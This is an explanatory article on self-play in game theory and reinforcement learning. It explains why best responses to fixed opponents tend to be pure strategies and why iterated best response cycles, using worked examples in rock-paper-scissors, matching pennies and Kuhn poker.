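# Best responses to best responses in self-play: why training against a fixed opponent gives pure strategies and leaves much of the strategy space untried

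## Games, mixed strategies and best responses

Self-play trains an agent to play a game by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent towards whatever scored better. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned this way in the 1950s, and TD-Gammon later reached expert level at backgammon with the same method. A successor of AlphaGo learned Go by self-play without using any human games.

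In self-play, what an agent learns depends on which version of itself it faces. Suppose an agent trains against one fixed opponent until it beats that opponent as heavily as it can. Its designers then freeze it and train a second agent to beat the first, then a third to beat the second. The claim at issue is that this procedure tends to produce agents that play deterministically, always doing the same thing in the same situation, and that the whole chain can leave much of the game untried.

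*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) applies this procedure to a security problem in which one program learns to eavesdrop on a quantum protocol for sharing secret keys and another learns to catch it. The two take turns training, each for 10,000 simulated episodes against a frozen opponent, and the sequence of attackers and defenders never settles. This could happen because the two sides are chasing each other, but also because retraining the same defender against the same attacker may give a different result each time. The study therefore measures that variation for comparison.

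### Rock-paper-scissors as a zero-sum game

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Two players choose at the same time, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The payoff matrix lists player 1's score for every pair of choices.

| Player 1 plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 receives the same numbers with the sign reversed. A two-player game whose payoffs always add up to zero, such as chess or two-handed poker, is called zero-sum.

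A pure strategy is a complete plan with no randomness, such as "always rock". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The expected payoff of one strategy against another is the sum of the matrix entries, each multiplied by the probability that the two players land on it. If player 2 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0, since its wins over scissors cancel its losses to paper. Paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, and scissors earns −¼. A player 1 who splits evenly between rock and paper gets the average of their two payoffs, ⅛.

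A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Paper is therefore the best response to the rock-leaning opponent. There can be more than one best response. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every strategy has an expected payoff of 0, so every strategy is a best response, including always playing rock.

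A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix uniformly. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Playing rock, paper or scissors in reply then has expected payoff $s-p$, $r-s$ or $p-r$, respectively. These payoffs sum to zero, so unless all three are zero, which requires $r=p=s=\tfrac13$, at least one pure reply has a positive expected payoff.

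The value of a game is the most that player 1 can guarantee on average, whatever player 2 does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that player 2 can also hold player 1 to this average. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that people want equilibrium strategies in such games because someone who follows one, and takes each seat equally often, can't lose on average to anybody. But an equilibrium strategy can miss the chance to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would earn 1 every time.

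### Measuring how badly a strategy can lose

Exploitability measures how much a worst-case opponent gains, beyond the value of the game. Write $u(x,y)$ for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for the pair as

$$\text{exploitability}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')}{2}$$

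The first term is the highest payoff anyone could get against player 2's strategy. The second is the lowest payoff an opponent could hold player 1's strategy to. Half the difference is what a worst-case opponent would win on average if it played each seat half the time.

If both players always play rock, the best payoff against them is 1, by playing paper, which also holds always-rock to −1. Exploitability is therefore (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the worst possible in this game, and it is the same for always-paper and always-scissors. If both players use the uniform mixture, no opponent can earn more than 0 against it or hold it below 0, so its exploitability is 0. The rock-leaning mixture has the wrong proportions, but its exploitability is ¼, three quarters lower than that of a pure strategy.

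Papers define exploitability differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, use the halved formula. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two players' exploitabilities, and Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, add up what each player could gain by switching. If player 1 always plays rock and player 2 mixes uniformly, the halved formula gives ½ and the other two give 1.

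Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Schmid points out that it gives a strong chess program with one losing line the same score as a program that always resigns, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time. A high score therefore doesn't show how often real opponents would find the weakness. Rudolph and colleagues observe, however, that in complex games low exploitability, even when it isn't zero, tends to go with winning reliably in practice.

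### Games with many moves

Rock-paper-scissors ends after one choice. In a longer game, a player needs a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each available action in every situation the player can meet. A situation is everything the player has seen and done so far, so the policy has to treat two states of the world alike if they look the same to the player.

A pure strategy in such a game fixes one action in advance for every situation, as a deterministic policy does. The number of pure strategies grows quickly with the size of the game. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck and a single bet, each player can face six situations with two actions in each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁵ nodes in its game tree, so its payoff matrix is far too large to write out. The matrix still exists in principle, so the definitions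 of best response, equilibrium and exploitability still apply.

A mixed strategy over complete plans is equivalent to a policy that randomises at each step, provided that players remember what they have seen and done. Mixing two policies half and half means drawing one of them at the start of each game and playing it to the end. Averaging their action probabilities in each situation generally gives a different result. In Schmid's example, one policy reaches a certain state 64% of the time and another reaches it 4% of the time. The half-and-half mixture therefore reaches it 34% of the time, but the policy with averaged probabilities reaches it only 25% of the time.

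Whether good play needs randomness depends mostly on what the players can see. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which the players move in turn and both know the full position and everything that led to it. Such a game always has a deterministic optimal policy, which one can find by working backwards from the final positions and choosing at each step the move that leads to the best result for the player whose turn it is. Randomizing between a better move and a worse one would only lower the expected result.

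In a game of imperfect information, something is hidden from at least one player or the players move simultaneously. The second case is an instance of the first, since moving simultaneously is equivalent to one player moving first and concealing the move. Rock-paper-scissors depends on this concealment. If player 2 sees player 1's choice before replying and the payoffs stay the same, player 2 can win every round by playing paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors. The value of the game to player 1 drops from 0 to −1, and neither player benefits from mixing.

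Poker needs mixing for a related reason. In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and sees the first player check should bluff one time in three. If the second player never bluffed, a bet after a check would always mean a king, and a first player with the queen could safely fold. If the second player always bluffed, a first player with the queen could profitably call.

Hidden information doesn't always force players to mix. If two players simultaneously name a number from 1 to 3 and the larger number wins, both should name 3.

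### Which opponent comes next

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, wrote that self-play had never been formally defined and that researchers disagreed about what it meant. Many used the term only for training against an exact copy of the current agent. Their broader framework has a stored set of policies from the training run (a population), a rule for choosing opponents from it, and a rule for adding and removing policies.

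The main variants of self-play can be sorted by how they choose the learner's next opponent, which is the difference that matters most here. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common rules. In the table below, the population already holds four strategies, stored in the order rock, paper, scissors, rock.

| Variant | Next opponent | In this example |
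|---|---|---|
| Latest only (naive or "vanilla" self-play, iterated best response) | The newest strategy | Always rock |
| Recent window | An even draw from the last few, here two | Half scissors, half rock |
| Fictitious play | An even draw from all past strategies | Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | Past strategies, with more weight on those that the learner struggles to beat | Half rock, half paper, if the learner now plays rock |
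| Double oracle | An equilibrium mixture of the stored strategies | A third each |

In the prioritised row, a draw counts as half a win, and each stored strategy is weighted by the learner's chance of failing to beat it. The last row comes from solving the restricted game, in which both players may choose only from the population, and training against its equilibrium. The second copy of rock does not change that equilibrium, but under fictitious play rock counts twice, so the mixture leans towards rock and the best response is paper.

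Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that iterated best response, fictitious play and double oracle are the same algorithm with different probability distributions over a population of policies. In each iteration, the learner trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that distribution, then adds it to the population. A no-regret learner instead adjusts its own mixture of strategies slightly after every round.

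The first row of the table combines iterated best response with self-play against the current copy, but the two behave differently in training. In iterated best response the opponent is static, meaning its strategy does not change while the learner trains. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) notes that a fixed opponent policy turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. A fixed mixture of opponents is static in the same sense. An agent that plays its own current copy, by contrast, faces an opponent that changes with every update.

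Training only against the latest opponent often goes in circles, but it takes little compute, so large projects tend to mix in some past opponents. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports playing 80% of training games against the latest version and 20% against past ones, with old versions that could still win chosen more often. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that projects are reluctant to sample all past policies equally because many games would be against opponents far too weak to teach the learner anything.

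*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares several of these choices in a card-shedding game. Agents trained against the current policy did best, slightly ahead of those trained against saved earlier versions. They also beat the results of agents trained only against Smart, a fixed deterministic player, which surprised the researchers because Smart was one of the test opponents. They guess that Smart kept leading games into the same few parts of the game tree, so the learner saw a narrower range of positions. This fits the claim that training against a fixed opponent leaves much of the strategy space untried, but here it is only a hypothesis about why those agents did worse. The training budget was small, and the researchers say a longer run might favour training against earlier versions.

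### Why most exact results concern two-player zero-sum games

Most of the exact results about these procedures concern two-player zero-sum games, because equilibria are easier to find and more useful there. Algorithms can find one in time polynomial in the size of the game. With more players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

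In a two-player zero-sum game, either player can use a strategy from any equilibrium and be guaranteed an expected payoff of at least the game's value. This guarantee doesn't hold in general-sum games. Schmid illustrates this with the game of chicken, recast as two drivers at a crossroads. Stopping has a payoff of 0 whatever the other driver does. Going has a small positive payoff if the other driver stops and a large negative payoff if both go. "I go, you stop" and "you go, I stop" are both equilibria. Two agents that learned different equilibria in separate training runs can therefore both go and crash, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

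## Why the best response to a fixed opponent is usually a pure strategy

A learner gains nothing by randomising against an opponent whose strategy never changes. The expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its actions, and an average can't be higher than its highest term.

### The payoff of a mixture is an average

Fix the opponent's strategy $y$ and write $u_i$ for the expected payoff of action $i$ against it. As long as $y$ stays the same, each $u_i$ is just a number. If the learner plays action $i$ with probability $x_i$, its expected payoff is

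$$u(x,y)=\sum_i x_i\,u_i\;\le\;\max_i u_i ,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Always playing the action with the largest $u_i$ reaches this upper limit. A mixture reaches it only if every action it uses has that same largest payoff, since any probability on a worse action lowers the average. So a pure best response always exists, and a mixed one exists only when two or more actions tie exactly for the best payoff.

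Geometrically, the possible mixtures of three actions form a triangle with the pure strategies at its corners, and the expected payoff is a linear function on that triangle. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a linear function always has a maximum at a corner, so a single agent acting alone never needs to randomise. Equilibrium play in games does require randomisation, and Garrido-Merchán traces many of the difficulties of learning in games to that difference.

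Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The unique best response is to play paper every time. Splitting evenly between rock and paper earns only 0.05.

The opponent is close to the uniform equilibrium, and its exploitability, the amount a worst-case rival would win from it per round, is only 0.1. The best response to it is always-paper, which is much more exploitable because scissors beats it every time. A learner that starts from the uniform mixture and switches to always-paper gains 0.1 points per round, but its exploitability rises from 0 to 1.

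### Opponents that call for the same answer

The bias towards rock could be larger or smaller without changing the answer. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are again the opponent's probabilities, rock has an expected payoff of $s-p$, paper $r-s$ and scissors $p-r$, so paper is the unique best response exactly when $r > 1/3$ and $s < 1/3$.

| Best response | Opponents it is best against |
|---|---|
| Paper | Rock more than ⅓, scissors less than ⅓ |
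| Scissors | Paper more than ⅓, rock less than ⅓ |
| Rock | Scissors more than ⅓, paper less than ⅓ |

The three regions each cover a third of the triangle of possible opponents. Two replies tie on the line between two regions, and all three tie where the lines meet, at the uniform mixture. An opponent picked at random from the triangle has zero probability of lying exactly on a line.

The same thing happens in any finite game. Suppose one action beats every alternative by at least $g$ against some opponent, and no payoff in the game is larger than $M$ in absolute value. If the opponent then changes its probabilities by a total of $\delta$, summing the absolute changes, the expected payoff of each action moves by at most $M\delta$. The best action's lead therefore shrinks by at most $2M\delta$, so it stays best as long as $\delta < g/(2M)$. In the example above, $g=0.1$ and $M=1$, so paper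 is guaranteed to stay best while the total change is below 0.05. This bound is slightly conservative, since paper stays best until the opponent plays scissors more than a third of the time or rock less than a third.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that a unique best response to a mixture remains the unique best response to every mixture close enough to it. They use this to argue that a modest number of well-spread training opponents can bring out many of the different best responses. The same fact limits what a learner can find when it trains against a single opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response is always-paper whether the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each, or plays only rock, so the learner's final strategy doesn't show how far its opponent was from equilibrium.

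Exact ties occur in practice, often because two moves lead to the same position or because two lines of play both guarantee a win. The learner may then mix between the tied options, but mixing does not increase its expected payoff.

### Games with many moves

In a longer game the learner chooses many times, and its early choices affect what it faces later. The standard model for one agent in this position is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. The rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

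A frozen opponent turns a game into such a process, because its moves become one more source of chance in the environment. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write this out. If the opponent plays action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $y(b\mid s)$, the learner faces the averaged rewards and transitions

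$$r_y(s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b),\qquad P_y(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards is then

$$Q(s,a)=r_y(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_y(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

In a game that must end, one can compute these values backwards from the last move. Each state then offers a choice among fixed numbers, so the averaging argument applies again and the action with the highest $Q$ is at least as good as any mixture. Choosing that action in every state gives a deterministic policy that is a best response. Ding (2026) states the general theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy that doesn't change over time.

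Even when the learner sees only part of the state, it doesn't need to randomise against a fixed opponent. Its policy then has to depend on what it has observed, but any randomised policy of this kind is equivalent to picking a deterministic one at random. Its expected payoff is the average of theirs, so at least one deterministic policy does at least as well. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) relies on the fact that deterministic policies can always achieve the best response in games where each player sees only part of the state.

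A deterministic policy can still play differently from match to match. For example, an opponent might toss a coin before a two-round match of rock-paper-scissors and then play either rock twice or paper twice. In the first round, paper has the highest expected payoff, ½. By the second round the learner knows which move the opponent is repeating, so it should answer rock with paper and paper with scissors. This policy earns an expected total of 1.5 without randomising. The learner can't see the coin toss, but its record of the match contains everything it could use to infer the result. This lets Bighashdel and colleagues apply the equivalence described earlier and treat a mixture of stored policies as a single opponent that randomises move by move.

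An opponent can react to the learner and still count as fixed, if its rule for reacting never changes. For example, it might copy whatever the learner played in the previous round. The learner then wins every round after the first by playing paper after its own rock, scissors after its own paper and rock after its own scissors. Over many rounds the learner plays each action a third of the time, like an equilibrium player, but anyone who knew its rule could beat it every time. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves the general result for opponents whose behaviour depends on a limited number of recent rounds. Those rounds serve as the state, and some best response depends only on them.

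Garrido-Merchán stresses that the reduction is exact only while the opponent stays frozen. It fails if both sides learn at once, because the rewards and transition probabilities then change with the opponent. A simple best response can also be hard to find. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, show that if a fixed opponent may base its moves on the whole history of the game, learning a best response to it can be as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. In a large game, a learner may therefore stop well short of the best response, though that response is still deterministic.

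### How a learner gets there

Learning algorithms usually start with a spread-out policy and gradually shift probability between actions. Hartline (2026) remarks in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that any reasonable learning algorithm facing a static opponent will learn to best-respond. Exponential weights is an example simple enough to solve. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\eta u_i}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $u_i$ is the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives this rule with a uniform starting policy.

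Against a fixed opponent, the learner multiplies by the same factor every round if it sees each action's expected payoff. After $T$ rounds from a uniform start, the probabilities are

$$x_i=\frac{e^{\eta T u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta T u_j}} .$$

The learner's strategy depends only on the product of the step size and the number of rounds. With the payoffs from the example (0 for rock, 0.1 for paper and −0.1 for scissors), the learner goes from an even split to nearly always playing paper as this product grows.

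| Step size × rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.00005 |

The odds of paper against rock are $e^{0.1\eta T}$, so they grow faster when the payoff gap, here 0.1, is larger. If the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and the others 33% each, the gap falls to 0.01, and the learner needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same odds. At $\eta T=50$ it would play paper only about half the time. A learner that stops early can therefore look mixed, but its proportions depend on how long it trained and are unrelated to the equilibrium.

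This update is closely related to natural policy gradient, a method used on larger problems. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that when the policy turns a table of scores into probabilities through the exponential function, natural policy gradient performs the same multiplication in every state of a Markov decision process, with the long-run value $Q$ under the current policy in place of the one-round payoff.

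Ordinary policy gradient, which changes each score in proportion to its effect on expected reward, converges to the same pure strategy, but more slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with exact gradients, a single state, fixed payoffs and one best action, the probability of that action tends to 1, and from a uniform start it rises at every step. The shortfall in expected reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. With natural policy gradient and a fixed payoff gap, it shrinks exponentially in the single-state case, as the formula above shows. Ordinary policy gradient is slower because it scales each action's update by the action's current probability, so the scores of rarely played actions change slowly. If the starting policy favours the second-best action, the best action can lose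 probability for a while before it recovers.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* reports a similar drift in a real card game. An agent trained with PPO, a popular policy gradient method, became steadily less random during training. By the end it often gave its most likely play a probability above 90%, even on the first trick, where the right choice was far from clear. The proof above doesn't cover this agent, because it played against its own current copy and so its opponent kept changing. But each update still treats the opponents in the latest batch of games as fixed and moves the policy towards whatever did best against them.

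Adding an entropy bonus to the payoff stops the drift towards a pure strategy. The bonus is $\tau H(x)$, where $H(x)=-\sum_i x_i\ln x_i$ is largest for the uniform mixture and zero for a pure strategy. Setting the derivative of the total to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives $x_i\propto e^{u_i/\tau}$. With $\tau=0.1$ in the example, the learner settles at about 0.67 paper, 0.24 rock and 0.09 scissors. These probabilities match the second row of the table, since $1/\tau=10$. The bonus keeps the learner at a point that an unregularised learner would pass through on its way to a pure strategy.

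That mixture is safer than always playing paper, because scissors wins an average of 0.42 a round against it instead of 1. But the mixture is still four times as exploitable as the opponent the learner trained against. Its proportions depend on the opponent's bias and the size of the bonus, so they match the equilibrium only by coincidence.

### Why a mixed opponent doesn't teach mixing

Perhaps the trouble lies with the opponent, and the learner would learn to mix well if it trained against someone who mixes well. The most favorable case for this idea is an opponent who plays an exact equilibrium strategy.

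The learner's own equilibrium mixture is a best response to such an opponent, so all the actions in it must earn the same. If one earned less than another, the learner could do better by moving probability from the worse to the better. Any other mixture of these actions therefore earns the same too. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns 0 against the uniform mixture, so the learner's score can't be used to tell whether it is playing the equilibrium strategy or always rock.

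When all actions have equal payoffs, the learner's strategy depends on where it started. Under exponential weights, the probabilities never change, so a learner that starts uniform in ordinary rock-paper-scissors stays uniform. It appears to have learned the equilibrium, but only because it started there.

The accident shows up when the payoffs change slightly. In the uneven-stakes game, rock beating scissors pays 2 and the other wins still pay 1. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, rock earns $2s-p$, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-2r$. All three are zero at the equilibrium, where the opponent plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. So a learner that starts uniform and trains against this opponent stays at a third each. An opponent who always plays rock would win ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ a round from that learner on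 average.

An entropy bonus doesn't help here. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that as the bonus shrinks to zero, the optimal policy approaches a uniform distribution over the tied best actions. In the uneven-stakes game, that again means playing each action a third of the time.

The purpose of the equilibrium proportions is to keep the other player from gaining by switching. In the uneven-stakes game, playing paper half the time makes the opponent's rock no better than its scissors. A frozen opponent never switches, so a learner can get these proportions badly wrong without lowering its payoff.

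Sampling noise can also push the learner towards a pure strategy. In practice the learner sees the opponent's actual moves, so its payoffs fluctuate around the tie. Against a uniform opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, paper does better than rock by 1 in two cases out of three and worse by 2 in the third. These differences average to zero, but their running total can drift far from zero. With a step size of 0.1, the logarithm of the odds between paper and rock has a standard deviation of about 14 after 10,000 rounds. A value of 5 makes one move about 150 times as likely as the other. A learner facing a perfect equilibrium opponent will therefore often come close to a pure strategy by chance, and the move it favours can change as training goes on.

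Real training opponents are only near equilibrium, and then there is a small gap in payoffs for the learner to follow. Kuhn poker gives an example with cards. Each player puts in one chip, and a bet costs one more. Suppose the first player always checks at the start, calls a bet with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen with probability $c$. The second player holds the jack. Checking loses one chip for certain. Betting loses two chips if the first player has the king. If the first player has the queen, betting loses two with probability $c$ and wins one otherwise. The two cards are equally likely, so a bluff earns

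$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\,(1-3c)=-\tfrac12-\tfrac32 c .$$

When $c=\tfrac13$, an equilibrium strategy for the first player, bluffing earns −1, the same as checking. If the first player calls 30% of the time, bluffing earns −0.95, and the best response is to bluff with every jack. If the first player calls 40% of the time, bluffing earns −1.1, and the best response is never to bluff. Bluffing a third of the time, the equilibrium strategy, is never the only best response to a fixed value of $c$.

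Training against an equilibrium opponent teaches the learner to avoid actions that lose to that opponent, but not how often to use the others. For example, the learner will find out that folding a king is a mistake, because folding it loses chips against any opponent who ever bets with a worse card.

### When a pure best response is the right goal

Sometimes the learner only has to beat one particular opponent who won't adapt. The best response is then the right target by definition, and the learner gains nothing from mixing that lowers its payoff.

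An equilibrium strategy can win much less than a best response against a fixed opponent. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forced the first player in Kuhn poker to check and then fold to any bet. The best response is to bet with every card, which wins one chip a hand. A second player that kept learning won 0.926 chips a hand, just short of the maximum because it always explored a little. A second player trained to equilibrium beforehand and then frozen won only 0.228, close to the theoretical prediction of 2/9, or 0.222. That prediction is the mean over the three cards: the equilibrium player bets with the king and wins one chip, checks with the queen and breaks even on average, and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, losing a third of a chip on average.

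Best responses are also useful for testing how exploitable an agent is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) froze copies of its Liar's Poker agent, Solly, at different stages of training and trained new agents to beat each one. It evaluated the new agents without random exploration so that each would play a deterministic best response. They won about 1.0 per game on average against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and less against later versions. An exploiting agent would itself be easy to beat, but that doesn't matter for this test.

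A best response can do badly when the opponent differs slightly from the one the learner trained against. Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, calls a best response to a model of an opponent "very brittle" for this reason. Always playing paper earns 0.1 against the opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and scissors 30%, but it loses 0.1 if the opponent really plays rock 30% and scissors 40%.

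Davis describes a compromise called the restricted Nash response, in which the learner trains against an opponent who follows the fixed model with probability $q$ and otherwise adapts to exploit the learner. At $q=0$ the result is an equilibrium strategy, and at $q=1$ it is the plain best response. Against the rock-leaning opponent in the example, the learner should play the uniform mixture until $q$ passes 5/6. From there until $q$ reaches 20/21, it should play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which earns 0.067 against the model and loses at most ⅓ on average to any opponent. It should always play paper only above 20/21, so it would need to be more than 95% sure of its model before a gain of a tenth of a point justified the pure response.

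A poker agent can also hedge by training against varied opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains an agent against strong versions from a league, past copies of itself, and a fixed set of hand-written flawed players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. The flawed players are there so that the agent learns to take advantage of weak play.

Training only against a fixed player may not be the quickest way to beat it. In the Big 2 comparison described earlier, the PPO agent trained only against Smart won 37.8% of its four-player games against three copies of Smart, while the agent trained against its own current policy won 43.5%. With unlimited data and exploration, the first agent should have reached a best response to Smart and done at least as well as the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

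## What happens when each side best-responds to the other in turn

Iterated best response repeats the step from the previous section, in which one side trains against a frozen opponent until it has a best response. Two players can do this in turn or simultaneously. Under alternating updates, player 1 responds to player 2's current strategy, then player 2 responds to player 1's new one, and so on. Under simultaneous updates, both players train at once, each against the strategy the other held at the end of the last round. If the game is symmetric, so that both seats have the same choices and payoffs, a single agent can play both sides, and each new version learns to beat the one before.

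In a game with finitely many pure strategies, a sequence of best responses must eventually stop changing or enter a cycle if the learner always breaks ties the same way. Each step then depends only on the current strategies, so the sequence repeats once it returns to strategies it has held before. *Evaluation and Learning in Two-Player Symmetric Games via Best and Better Responses* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats self-play as a walk on a graph with an arrow from each strategy to its best responses. A sink equilibrium is a group of strategies that the walk can't leave, and within which it can get from any strategy to any other. It may be a single strategy or a long cycle.

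### Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies

A single agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of win rates against the previous version would stay at 100%. Yet every version has the maximum exploitability of 1.

With two players and alternating updates, the cycle has six steps.

| Who has just trained | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
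|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Rock | Paper | Player 2 |
| Player 1 | Scissors | Paper | Player 1 |
| Player 2 | Scissors | Rock | Player 2 |
| Player 1 | Paper | Rock | Player 1 |
| Player 2 | Paper | Scissors | Player 2 |
| Player 1 | Rock | Scissors | Player 1 |
| Player 2 | Rock | Paper | Player 2 |

Whoever trained last wins every game. If both players update at the same time from the same starting pair, they go through the same six pairs in the same order, because the player who is already winning keeps the same move. But if both start with rock, they both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and every game is a draw.

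In the simpler game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose both start with heads. Player 2 switches to tails, player 1 follows, player 2 goes back to heads, and player 1 follows again, so after four updates both are showing heads again.

### What it means if the sequence stops

Schmid proves that if a sequence of best responses stops changing, the strategies it has reached form a Nash equilibrium. Write $\pi_1^t$ and $\pi_2^t$ for the two strategies after round $t$ of simultaneous updates. By construction,

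$$\pi_1^t \text{ is a best response to } \pi_2^{t-1},\qquad \pi_2^t \text{ is a best response to } \pi_1^{t-1}.$$

If neither strategy changed in the last round, so that $\pi_1^{t-1}=\pi_1^t$ and $\pi_2^{t-1}=\pi_2^t$, then each is a best response to the other, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

A round of best responses identifies an equilibrium only if neither player changes strategy. Suppose both players in matching pennies start with heads and update simultaneously. In the first round, player 1, who wins when the coins match, keeps heads while player 2 switches to tails, and the resulting pair is not an equilibrium.

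The lemma also has an approximate version. If player 1 would gain $a$ by retraining and player 2 would gain $b$, then the exploitability of the pair, by the halved formula, is $(a+b)/2$. A designer can therefore stop when neither side gains much from retraining. The reliability of this test depends on how good the learner is, since a training run that finds no improvement may have missed one.

By the lemma, a sequence of pure strategies can never settle in a game whose equilibria are all mixed, such as rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies. More training or a better optimiser won't change this. Only a sequence of mixed strategies could settle in such a game, and that would depend on the exact ties described in the previous section.

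The sequence can cycle even when the game has a pure equilibrium. Schmid adds a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, water, which draws against every action. Both players choosing water is a pure equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching. A sequence that starts with rock still goes on to paper, scissors and rock again, because the winning action always scores 1 and water scores 0.

### Why averaging the cycle is no general cure

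In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the cycle spends a third of its time on each move, which is the equilibrium mixture. The cycle in matching pennies also averages to the equilibrium. Perhaps a designer could let the agents keep cycling and then play the average of all the strategies they produced.

The uneven-stakes game shows why this fails in general. Let the payoff for rock beating scissors be $k$ instead of 1, so the uneven-stakes game has $k=2$. For every positive $k$, paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, so the cycle is the same and its average is a third of each move.

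The equilibrium does depend on $k$. The calculation from the previous section, with $k$ in place of 2, gives these probabilities of rock, paper and scissors:

$$r=s=\frac{1}{k+2},\qquad p=\frac{k}{k+2}.$$

Against the cycle's average, always-rock earns $(k-1)/3$ a round.

| Rock beating scissors pays | Equilibrium (rock, paper, scissors) | Always-rock earns against the cycle's average |
|---|---|---|
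| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 |
| 2 | ¼, ½, ¼ | ⅓ |
| 4 | ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ | 1 |
| 10 | 1/12, 5/6, 1/12 | 3 |

When $k=10$, the average has a larger worst-case loss than always-paper, one of the pure strategies that went into it. The average loses 3 points a round to always-rock, while always-paper never loses more than 1 to any opponent.

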